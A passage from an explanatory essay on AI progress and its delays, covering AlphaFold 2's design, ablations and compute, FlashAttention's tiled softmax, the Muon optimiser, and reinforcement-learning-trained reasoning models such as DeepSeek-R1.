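The sum runs over all sequences s, and a and b are lists of numbers that the network computes for each sequence and position. If a and b were fixed codes for each amino acid, the sum would be close to the correlation calculation of the 1990s. The network instead learns what to correlate, and it repeats this step in every block as its representation of the protein improves.

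Distances in space must also agree with one another. If i is 5 Å from k, and k is 6 Å from j, then i and j cannot be more than 11 Å apart. The Evoformer has operations that let each pair learn from the triangles it belongs to, for example

pair(i, j) ← pair(i, j) + Σₖ a(i, k) × b(j, k)

where a and b now come from the pair array. Nothing in this formula enforces the rule about distances. It only makes the relevant numbers meet, and training does the rest. For 256 positions there are 65,536 pairs and nearly 17 million combinations of i, j and k, so this part is expensive.

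The structure module turns the pair array into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid triangle that can move and turn freely, ignoring the links between them. All the triangles start at the same point, and eight rounds of attention and movement spread them out. AlphaFold 1 instead twisted a connected chain, which took many steps because each twist moved everything beyond it.

During training, the loss compares the predicted structure with the true one once for each amino acid. It lines up that amino acid's predicted triangle with the true triangle, then averages the distances between all the atoms' predicted and true positions, capping large distances. This penalises mirror images, which comparing only the distances between atoms within each structure would miss.

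The network feeds its output back in as input and runs again, a process the team calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks give 192 stages of refinement. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the intermediate shapes. The predicted shapes of some proteins settled within a few blocks, while that of a difficult coronavirus protein kept changing almost to the end.

An initial version of the network predicted the shapes of about 350,000 proteins of unknown structure. The final version trained on the high-confidence predictions together with the experimental data.

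### No single part explains the gain

Jumper and colleagues retrained the network many times with one or more parts missing, and concluded that a variety of mechanisms contribute to its accuracy. Jumper has since given figures for some of these ablations. Many people had credited equivariance, a property of the structure module's attention that makes the calculation rotate with the protein. In his June 2025 talk, *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, he said that removing this attention, and all the equivariance with it, lost two or three of the roughly 30 points that separate the two AlphaFolds. In the 2026 interview he said "maybe two and a half", or about 8% of the gain. Giving the network pairwise correlations instead of the sequences themselves lowered the score by one or two points. The most damaging ablation lowered it by 12 or 15, only about half the difference between AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold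 1.

These losses understate what the parts do, because the parts overlap. When the team removed equivariant attention and recycling together, accuracy "cratered". Jumper explained that the team had solved most problems in two ways, so the system could lose either solution but not both. Similarly, according to the paper, a network with only one of the two kinds of triangle operation is still highly accurate, though having both is better. Adding up the single losses therefore can't account for the 30 points, and testing every combination of ten parts would take 1,024 training runs.

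An intermediate version of AlphaFold 2 used both attention and convolutions, which combine neighbouring entries of a grid, as in image recognition. Removing the convolutions without replacing them made the network smaller and more accurate on new proteins. Convolutions are designed for grids where nearby entries are related, but parts of a protein that are far apart along the chain often touch.

### How much data the design needed

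DeepMind released the trained network without its training code. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole system in *OpenFold* and matched the original. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes OpenFold's training data, reports that OpenFold averaged 73.8 GDT on 90 protein domains from the 2022 contest, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2.

The team then trained the same design on small random samples of the experimental structures, without any predicted ones. lDDT, the score used here, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby amino acids.

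| Protein chains in training | Share of the full set | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| 132,000 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.64 |

AlphaFold 1 had a median of 0.62 at CASP in 2018. This is the basis of Jumper's claim that AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the data was at least as good as AlphaFold 1, so that the research was worth a hundredfold increase in data. (In the 2026 interview he put the sample at around 15,000 structures, which is ten times too many.)

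The result is impressive, but the comparison is rougher than the "clean 100x" he described in the interview. The 0.62 and the 0.64 come from different sets of proteins, which may differ in difficulty. The experiment also reduced only the number of known structures. Each of the 1,000 chains still came with an alignment from modern sequence databases, and AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on such alignments. Finally, lDDT doesn't detect some failures. Ahdritz and colleagues warn that their briefly trained models had not learned the rarer local shapes.

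The variety of the training proteins mattered more than their number. A model trained on 5% of the known fold types, about 2,000 chains, scored 0.567 on a common test set, against 0.806 for one trained on all the fold types. A model trained on 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. Even so, a model trained almost entirely on proteins made of spirals (alpha helices) scored 0.689 on the same test set, which also contains flat sheets.

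A lack of known protein structures therefore probably did not hold the field back. The Protein Data Bank passed 50,000 entries in 2008, and these must have included well over 10,000 different chains.

It is less certain that enough protein sequences were available earlier. Accuracy falls sharply when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves little beyond 100. AlphaFold 2 used two collections, built largely from DNA in soil, seawater and similar samples, that did not exist in that form before 2017. Leaving out either one lowered the average CASP score by less than a point, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because predictions for a few proteins became much worse. A version built in 2010, with far fewer sequences to search, would presumably have worked for large protein families and failed for many small ones.

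### The feasibility date

The final model trained on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, or 64 chips, for about eleven days. With the chip's speed at 30% of its peak, as before,

64 × 3.2 × 10¹⁸ × 11 ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

Jumper's rounder figure of two weeks gives 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The initial model, which produced the predicted structures, had to be trained separately. Each prediction took about a minute on one GPU, for a total of about 250 GPU-days, a small amount of compute compared with the training.

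As a check on the AlphaFold 2 estimate, the full training of OpenFold, a nearly identical network, took about 50,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. At 30% of their peak speed, that comes to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, more than seven times the AlphaFold 2 estimate. Most likely the GPUs ran far below 30%, at about 4% if OpenFold did the same arithmetic as AlphaFold 2. A researcher with older GPUs might also have run them far below peak speed, so the higher figure is a useful pessimistic estimate.

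| Basis of the estimate | Training FLOP | 1,000 GPUs of 2010 | 100 GPUs of 2015 | 1,000 GPUs of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's TPU time | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 8 weeks | 4.6 months | 2 weeks |
| OpenFold's GPU time | 1.7 × 10²² | 14 months | 2.9 years | 3.5 months |

Few groups could have trained one network on a thousand GPUs in 2015, and almost none could have in 2010, but DeepMind was able to soon after 2015. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, beginning with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017, which is about ninety times the lower estimate for AlphaFold 2 and twelve times the higher one.

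A rich company could probably have done the final run by about 2016, and a well-equipped university group by about 2018. The lag is four years for the company and two for the university group, both under the five-year mark.

Several of AlphaFold 2's parts, including the transformer, were newer than that. In late 2018, Google's BERT popularized hiding parts of a text and training a network to fill them in, and AlphaFold 2 does the same with its aligned sequences. Attention along the rows and columns of a grid dates from 2019, as does the method AlphaFold 2 uses to learn from its own predictions. The team finished the system within about a year of the newest of these parts, as the transformer's inventors had done with the parts they used.

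### The search behind the final run

The slides for Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, show how the team arrived at AlphaFold 2. After AlphaFold 1, the team deliberately stopped using evolutionary information for a while, which forced it to abandon its highly tuned system and learn how to build physics into a network. Around October 2018, the team fed AlphaFold 1's predicted distances into an early structure module. The result was about 2 GDT worse than the published system, but it suggested that one network could do the whole job. The team then went back to the evolutionary data, using attention and the filling-in task, and got better results almost immediately.

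The published compute figure includes none of that. In the 2025 talk, Jumper warned his audience not to get distracted by the figure for the final model, because the real cost is "the cost of ideas that didn't work". He thinks a very successful researcher in this field is wrong nine times out of ten.

A rough estimate of the compute used in the search depends heavily on how long each experiment had to run. Jumper compares the system to 18 doubles in baseball instead of one or two home runs. If that means 18 useful ideas, and each took ten attempts, there were 180 experiments. If each needed a full training run, the search took 4 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. But OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of its training time. If a run of that length was enough to judge an idea, the search took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or less than six full runs. At the higher figure,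 hardly anyone could have paid for the search before 2018, so there is no lag to explain. At the lower figure, a company could have paid for it in 2016.

DeepMind also had many specialists working on AlphaFold 2. The paper has 34 authors, many of whom worked on the project for years. Jumper calls this a small group, and it is small for a technology company. One reviewer told the team that the paper held six or seven papers' worth of ideas. A university laboratory would have found it hard to keep so many specialists on one project, because each of them needs separate papers to build a career.

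### Ideas, or engineering with a large budget

Jumper attributes AlphaFold 2's success to ideas. Everyone had access to the same public protein structures, and AlphaFold 1 and 2 used the same training set, so new data cannot explain the difference between them. He calls AlphaFold 2 "the opposite" of the bitter lesson as people try to apply it, because the team built a lot of knowledge about proteins into the network. He also says that replacing the convolutional network of earlier systems with an ordinary transformer leaves accuracy about the same.

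A commenter in a 2021 forum thread, *AlphaFold 2 paper released*, drew almost the reverse lesson, arguing that in physics the winning laboratories will be those that put fifty years of measurements into a common format and spend $30,000 training a large transformer on them. The commenter is right about the data, because without the Protein Data Bank there would have been nothing to train on. But other groups had the same data and could buy the same chips, and in 2020 their typical errors were three times as large as AlphaFold 2's.

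The stronger sceptical reading is that AlphaFold 2 was ordinary engineering on an unusually large budget. None of the 18 doubles was a great discovery. The team proposed changes, measured them and kept the few that helped, and anyone with the budget for enough experiments might have reached a similar design. Jumper's description, "grinding 1% at a time", fits this reading well.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information. So a budget like DeepMind's was not necessary once people knew that the problem could be solved and roughly how. But DeepMind had to search for that knowledge, and the academics did not have to repeat its failed experiments. The two readings are closer than they seem, because the breakthrough came from ideas that took many experiments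 to find. DeepMind has not published how many.

### A bet on older methods with more compute

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2021 about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. A commenter looking for a bet on which they would disagree suggested that Yudkowsky would back AlphaFold 2 and Christiano would back earlier algorithms with ten times the compute.

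The suggestion seems to have gone no further, and nobody has published the experiment. The indirect evidence favours AlphaFold 2. OpenFold reached 90% of its final score, or about 0.75, in a thirtieth of its training time, and AlphaFold 1 scored only 0.62. AlphaFold 2's design would therefore probably stay ahead even if AlphaFold 1 had ten times as much compute. AlphaFold 1 also had a weakness that more compute would not have fixed. It fitted its chain to the predicted distances in a separate step, so the network could not learn from errors in the final shape.

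The terms would still have needed clarifying. "Ten times the compute" could mean ten times what AlphaFold 1 used or what AlphaFold 2 used. The money might also have been spent on further experiments instead of a longer run, in which case the older method would soon have changed.

A win for AlphaFold 2 would not have settled the larger argument either, because progress was more gradual than it looked from outside DeepMind. Outsiders saw only two results, in 2018 and 2020, which were 30 GDT points apart. Between them, DeepMind built a series of intermediate systems, including one slightly worse than AlphaFold 1, and most of the steps were small. The improvement looked sudden partly because the CASP contest was held every two years and DeepMind published little in between.

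### What simpler successors kept

DeepMind used its ablations to design AlphaFold 3 (2024), which also handles DNA, drugs and other molecules that bind to proteins. The intermediate shapes had shown that, after the first few layers, AlphaFold 2 used most of its capacity to improve the geometry. The team therefore cut the processing of aligned sequences to a few layers and replaced the rest with a simpler stack, the Pairformer. Jumper says this improved performance. The team also removed the equivariant attention and used a diffusion model to place the atoms, but kept the pair array and its triangle operations.

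*SimpleFold* (2025), from Apple, drops those as well. It consists of general-purpose transformer blocks and is trained with flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, plus one extra loss term for local distances. Its largest version has 3 billion weights and is competitive on standard tests. Most of the specialised components used in 2020 are therefore unnecessary today.

A plain transformer still might not have worked in 2020. SimpleFold was trained on about nine million structures that earlier models had predicted, about sixty times as many as experimenters had measured when DeepMind built AlphaFold 2. Instead of using an alignment, it gets its information about evolution from a large language model trained on protein sequences. ESMFold, an earlier system that did the same, needed a language model with 15 billion weights and was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Bertoline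 and colleagues report that it averaged 0.68 on the 2020 CASP proteins, against 0.85 for AlphaFold 2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

AlphaFold 2's specialised parts helped it learn from scarce data. They became much less valuable once AlphaFold 2 and related models had produced plenty of predicted structures to train on. Sutton's argument that general methods overtake hand-built ones may apply to protein structure prediction, but here the general method learned from the hand-built one's predictions.

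## FlashAttention and the Muon optimiser (2022 and 2024)

FlashAttention and Muon both speed up language model training. FlashAttention (2022) computes the transformer's attention while moving less data, and Muon (2024) changes how training uses gradients to update the model's weights. A researcher could test FlashAttention in milliseconds on one chip, and an early version of Muon in seconds, whereas AlphaFold 2 took a large team and an expensive final run.

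### Why memory limited attention

A GPU keeps most of its data in a large, slow memory and copies small portions into a fast memory on the chip for calculations. On NVIDIA's A100, the slow memory holds 40 or 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2 TB a second. The fast memory delivers about 19 TB a second but holds only 20 MB, split into 108 pieces.

Standard attention computes a score for every pair of word fragments and writes all the scores to slow memory. It reads them back for the softmax, writes out the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) timed this in *FlashAttention* on a medium-sized GPT-2 with 64 texts of 1,024 fragments each. The scores take 2.1 GB, five times as much as the queries, keys and values together.

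| One pass, including gradients | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, billions of operations | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from slow memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Moving 40.3 GB at 1.5 TB a second takes 27 ms, while the arithmetic would take less than 3 ms at the chip's peak speed. FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but runs almost six times as fast.

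### The running softmax

The remedy is to split the calculation into tiles that fit in fast memory. The softmax makes this difficult because it divides by a total over all the scores. Programs also subtract the largest score before taking exponentials, because a score of 89 or more would overflow, but the largest score may be in the last tile.

Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, solved this by keeping a running maximum m and a running total d. For each new score x,

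new m = max(old m, x)

new d = old d × e^(old m − new m) + e^(x − new m)

Attention also needs a running sum a of the values v, which follows the same rule with v × e^(x − new m) as the last term. With four invented scores and values:

| Score x | Value v | Maximum m | Total d | Sum a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1.000 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 1.368 | 17.36 |
| 4 | 30 | 4 | 1.185 | 32.35 |
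| 3 | 40 | 4 | 1.553 | 47.06 |

The third score is a new maximum, so the program multiplies the old total and sum by e⁻², or 0.135, before adding the new terms. The output is 47.06 / 1.553 = 30.3, exactly what the ordinary softmax gives.

Tiles combine in the same way. The first two scores give m = 2 and d = 1.368, the last two give m = 4 and d = 1.368, and combining them gives d = 1.368 × 0.135 + 1.368 = 1.553. The scores never have to leave fast memory. Training uses the attention weights again to compute gradients, and FlashAttention does extra arithmetic because it recalculates them from the saved maximum and total.

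### Measured speedups

Dao and colleagues trained whole models on eight A100 GPUs and compared the times with those of existing programs:

| Model | Existing program | Its time | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 small | NVIDIA's Megatron | 4.7 days | 2.7 days |
| GPT-2 medium | NVIDIA's Megatron | 11.5 days | 6.9 days |
| BERT-large | NVIDIA's record holder | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes |

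Training with FlashAttention was 3.5 times as fast as with a popular library, 1.7 times as fast as with Megatron, a carefully optimised program, and only 15% faster than the holder of a speed record, which trained on texts of 512 fragments. The speedup is larger for longer texts. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 small trained faster on 4,096 fragments at a time than Megatron's version did on 1,024, and it predicted text better. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports a typical speedup of two to three times over standard PyTorch code.

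FlashAttention raises the share of a chip's peak speed that training can use. The feasibility dates hold this share fixed at 30%. A compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP would not capture the improvement, because FlashAttention increases the FLOP count.

### Why it took five years

Tiling was an old technique. Dao and colleagues cite 1991 compiler research that rearranged calculations to keep data close to the processor, and a 1988 analysis of memory traffic in sorting. Milakov and Gimelshein of NVIDIA adapted their running softmax from a 1962 method for computing a variance. They wanted to speed up the last step of a language model, choosing among words, and their softmax alone ran up to 1.3 times as fast. At the end of their paper they suggested merging the softmax with the layer before it to reduce memory traffic further, but called this "more challenging". Four years later, FlashAttention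 did much the same inside attention.

When transformers were new, there was little demand for a method like FlashAttention. The 2017 transformer translated single sentences, which are too short for the attention scores to take up much memory. Memory speed was also less of a bottleneck on the chips of the time. By the manufacturer's rated speeds, the P100 GPUs that trained the first transformers could do about 30 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. The figure rose to about 140 for the V100, released later in 2017, and 200 for the A100 in 2020.

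From about 2019, many researchers tried to make transformers read longer texts, mostly by approximating attention to reduce the arithmetic. Dao and colleagues tested six of these approximations on a set of long-text tasks. The approximations ran 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as standard attention, but five of the six were less accurate. FlashAttention, which computes attention exactly, ran 2.4 times as fast.

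Software was part of the reason researchers missed the better option. Most write networks in PyTorch or TensorFlow, where the softmax takes a single line of code and the programmer has no fine control over which memory holds the result. Dao and colleagues had to write in CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level language, and started from attention code written by NVIDIA engineers. They describe the work as a significant engineering effort that must be repeated for each new variant of attention. Few people knew both this kind of programming and transformer research.

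*Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) came close to FlashAttention five months earlier, and its shortfall shows how much the tools mattered. The two Google researchers combined tiles with a running softmax, which cut the extra memory for a text of 16,384 fragments from 1 GB to 17 MB. They wrote that the trick "appears to have been simply overlooked by the community", though they later learned that another group had published part of it in 2019 for a different purpose. But their version ran 13% slower than standard attention on a text of that length, and 35% slower when it also computed gradients. They suggest this was partly because they used TPUs, on which standard attention already balances arithmetic against memory traffic.

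Compute clearly did not hold FlashAttention back, though the length of the delay is less striking. FlashAttention came five years after the transformer and four years after the running softmax, but only about three years after handling long texts became a popular problem, and a three-year lag needs no special explanation.

### What Muon changes

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent uses only the latest gradient, but most optimisers smooth the gradients over recent steps, which is called momentum. Adam then divides each weight's smoothed gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients also move. AdamW, a version that also shrinks all weights slightly at every step (weight decay), was the default for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

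AdamW adjusts every weight separately. Muon treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. Any matrix M can be written as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ lists the strength of each. Muon replaces every strength with roughly 1, leaving UVᵀ, an operation called orthogonalisation. This keeps a few strong directions from dominating what the layer learns.

Computing U and V exactly is too slow to do at every step. Muon instead divides M by its overall size to get X, and then repeats this calculation five times:

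X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This is a Newton–Schulz iteration. It keeps the directions the same and changes each strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Suppose M has two directions with strengths 3 and 0.3. Dividing by the overall size gives 0.995 and 0.100. One round turns them into 0.70 and 0.34, the second into 1.11 and 0.99, and the fifth into 0.70 and 0.71, which removes the tenfold difference. The strengths never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, reports that this matters little. The large first coefficient lifts weak directions quickly.

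### A race to train a small model

Keller Jordan runs a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, which means giving the correct next fragment a probability of about 4% on average. Contestants may change almost anything except the data.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting program |
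| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and position signals |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 minutes | Improvements to Muon |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | Many further changes |

Jordan had worked out much of Muon's design in an earlier contest on CIFAR-10 photographs, where a run took about three seconds on one A100. He took the Newton–Schulz iteration from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, which Bernstein had sent him.

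The contest is a better test than most papers on optimisers, because a new method must beat the current record, which rivals have a reason to tune well. Varunneal, a contestant, quotes Jordan as saying "I only trust speedruns". Muon takes slightly longer per step than AdamW, so anyone who could tune AdamW to make as much progress per step could have set a record by switching back. The next twelve records, set by seven researchers, all kept Muon.

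Muon's ancestors are considerably older. In 2015 David Carlson and colleagues trained networks with orthogonalised gradients, using a slower method and no momentum. Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, multiplies the gradient G by matrices that it builds up over many steps. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, show that if it uses only the current step, the update is

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

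because each strength s becomes s^(−1/2) × s × s^(−1/2) = 1. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalised gradients before applying momentum, the reverse of Muon's order, and found that well-tuned ordinary gradient descent with momentum did better.

None of this needed much compute. Assuming GPUs run at 30% of peak speed, the first Muon record took about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which eight GPUs from 2015 could have done in three days. A single GPU from 2010 could have done the arithmetic for more than 150 of the CIFAR-10 runs in a day, although those runs were fast because of many later techniques.

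Small batches would have made Muon less attractive in earlier years. Muon's iteration increases training arithmetic by a fraction of at most 5 × width / batch size. In the contest, with a width of 768 and 524,288 fragments per step, that limit was 0.7%. With the original transformer's width and batch size, it would have been about 10%.

### Does the advantage last in larger models?

Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi language models, found that Muon's advantage shrank as it trained larger models on more text. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, traced part of the problem to weights that kept growing, and added weight decay. They also corrected the size of the updates. Muon typically changes each weight in a 4,096-wide matrix by 1/√4,096, or 0.016, before the learning rate is applied, so large matrices learn too slowly. They multiplied this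 by 0.2 × √4,096 to get 0.2, which is about the same as AdamW's update. With both changes, Muon matched AdamW using 52% of the training FLOP.

Moonshot then used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon.

The twofold gain may reflect AdamW's settings as much as Muon itself. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that correcting the learning rate alone could double the speed of a widely used AdamW setup. They compared eleven optimisers, tuning each separately on smaller models and extrapolating the settings to the largest. Muon and similar methods were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where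 Muon no longer improved scores on ordinary tests. From fitted curves, they projected that Muon would be slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights.

Later experiments at larger sizes don't support that extrapolation. Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, trained models of up to 72 billion weights on as many as 3 trillion fragments. Muon and SOAP, a descendant of Shampoo, consistently beat AdamW, most clearly with large batches of up to 100 million fragments, where AdamW got worse. The researchers set the learning rates by matching the size of the updates instead of searching separately for each optimiser, so some of the objection from Wen and colleagues may still apply. But large laboratories want large batches, which spread the work over more chips, so performing well with them is a practical advantage that a comparison at modest batch sizes would miss.

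The extra time Muon adds to each step depends heavily on how it is coded. When NVIDIA replaced AdamW with Muon on 256 GPUs, Kimi K2's own calculations slowed by only about 2%. In the small experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), the standard Muon code took up more than half the training time. Muon beat AdamW in every comparison that used equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when the two were compared by training time.

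Developers usually fine-tune a language model on a smaller set of examples before releasing it. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once the initial training uses enough text, models trained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. Larger models reach that point with fewer fragments of text per weight. If this holds for the largest models, Muon's advantage is smaller than its lower loss in the main training run suggests.

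Muon therefore has a longer lag than FlashAttention but a less certain benefit. It appeared nine years after orthogonalised gradients and six years after Shampoo. The lag is well past the five-year mark, even allowing for the smaller batches of the early years. Many people were looking for a better optimiser during this period, but many of them published improvements that disappeared once somebody tuned AdamW properly, which made a real improvement hard to recognise.

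Experiments that need little compute may not be enough on their own to find such ideas. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect let AI agents compete in Jordan's contest and released the logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new methods and needed the records set by humans to keep improving.

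## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (2024 and 2025)

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before answering. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent one, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. The rule used to train these models dates from 1992, and applying it to R1 cost only about $294,000. But the training starts from a base model, a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and R1's base model cost about twenty times as much. The need for an expensive base model seems to have delayed reasoning models.

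### Rewarding answers that check out

In much of mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer automatically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives these verifiable rewards as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models. The language model writes some working and a final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each weight w then changes by the simplest policy-gradient rule:

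new w = old w + step size × reward × ∂ log p/∂w

Here p is the probability the model gave to its whole output, including the working. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the individual tokens' probabilities (tokens are words or word fragments), so one reward at the end makes every step of a successful attempt more likely. Some of those steps were useless or wrong, and only averaging over many attempts separates them from the good ones.

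DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and replaces the reward with a score:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model answers four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
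| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 400 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have scored +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an answer with the rarer outcome always counts for more. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

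### From REINFORCE to R1

Ronald Williams published the basic rule, called REINFORCE, in 1992. It can only strengthen successes that already occur, and no language model of the time could have solved a word problem, even with repeated tries. By early 2022, large models could solve some, and Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that they did better when the prompt included a few worked examples. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, leads the models to write out intermediate steps of their own.

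About two months later, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a training loop. A model with 6 billion weights wrote working for thousands of questions. The researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process. They point out that this approximates the policy-gradient rule, since discarding a wrong attempt is the same as giving it a reward of 0. When the model got a question wrong, they also showed it the answer and asked for working that led to it.

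The loop worked on narrow tasks. The model began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit addition, and after 16 rounds it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits. On common-sense questions it nearly matched a model thirty times larger. But it solved only about 11% of the school maths problems in GSM8K.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in 2024, seven months before o1. The gains were useful but not a breakthrough. GRPO raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on harder competition problems.

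*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model of May 2024, with the later reasoning models o1 and R1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, the December version of o1 79.2%, and R1 79.8%. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only to 13.4%, so extra computation on each question does not by itself explain the gap.

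R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, is the cleanest test of the method. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, V3-Base, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the January preprint). Its written reasoning became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper on 17 September 2025, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

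### The feasibility date

Guo and colleagues give the GPU-hours for each stage and assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The FLOP figures below for reinforcement learning are based on GPUs running at an assumed 30% of peak speed. Those for the base model are based on the rule of thumb, with 37 billion weights active per token and 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | FLOP |
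|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 4.4 × 10²² |
| Base model | – | about $6 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the base model's cost. The FLOP figures for reinforcement learning are probably too high, because the GPUs spend much of their time generating text one token at a time, which uses them inefficiently. The figures also understate development compute, because the $294,000 total leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments with the method on a smaller model.

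A rich company could have paid for the R1-Zero run in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much compute, but not for training the base model. That would have taken about 100 days on 4,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, a chip from 2020. Google trained PaLM, a language model that needed a similar amount of compute, in 2022, so 2022 is a reasonable feasibility date for the whole system. The lag is then about two years for o1 and three for R1, and neither needs a special explanation.

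If o1 needed all the compute that went into it, there may be no lag. Epoch AI estimates that R1, including its base model, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. R1 suggests that the larger amount was not necessary, though DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that o1 worked.

### Why weak models learn so little

The table of four answers shows why the base model matters so much. If a model solves a question with probability p, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability

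1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

About 81% of groups are useful when p = 10%, but only 1.6% are when p = 0.1%, so the weaker model needs about fifty times as many attempts to get the same number of useful groups. More sampling could in principle make up for the lower success rate, but the compute required soon becomes impractical.

Experiments at both ends of the period fit this. Zelikman and colleagues could not get the STaR loop to start with GPT-2, a 2019 model, even on arithmetic. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion weights. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights all improved substantially.

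Model size was not the only factor, however. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was no larger than the 7-billion-parameter model that had failed. After training, it scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. Alibaba had released the original model in August 2024, before o1 came out, so it could not have learned the method from examples of o1's reasoning.

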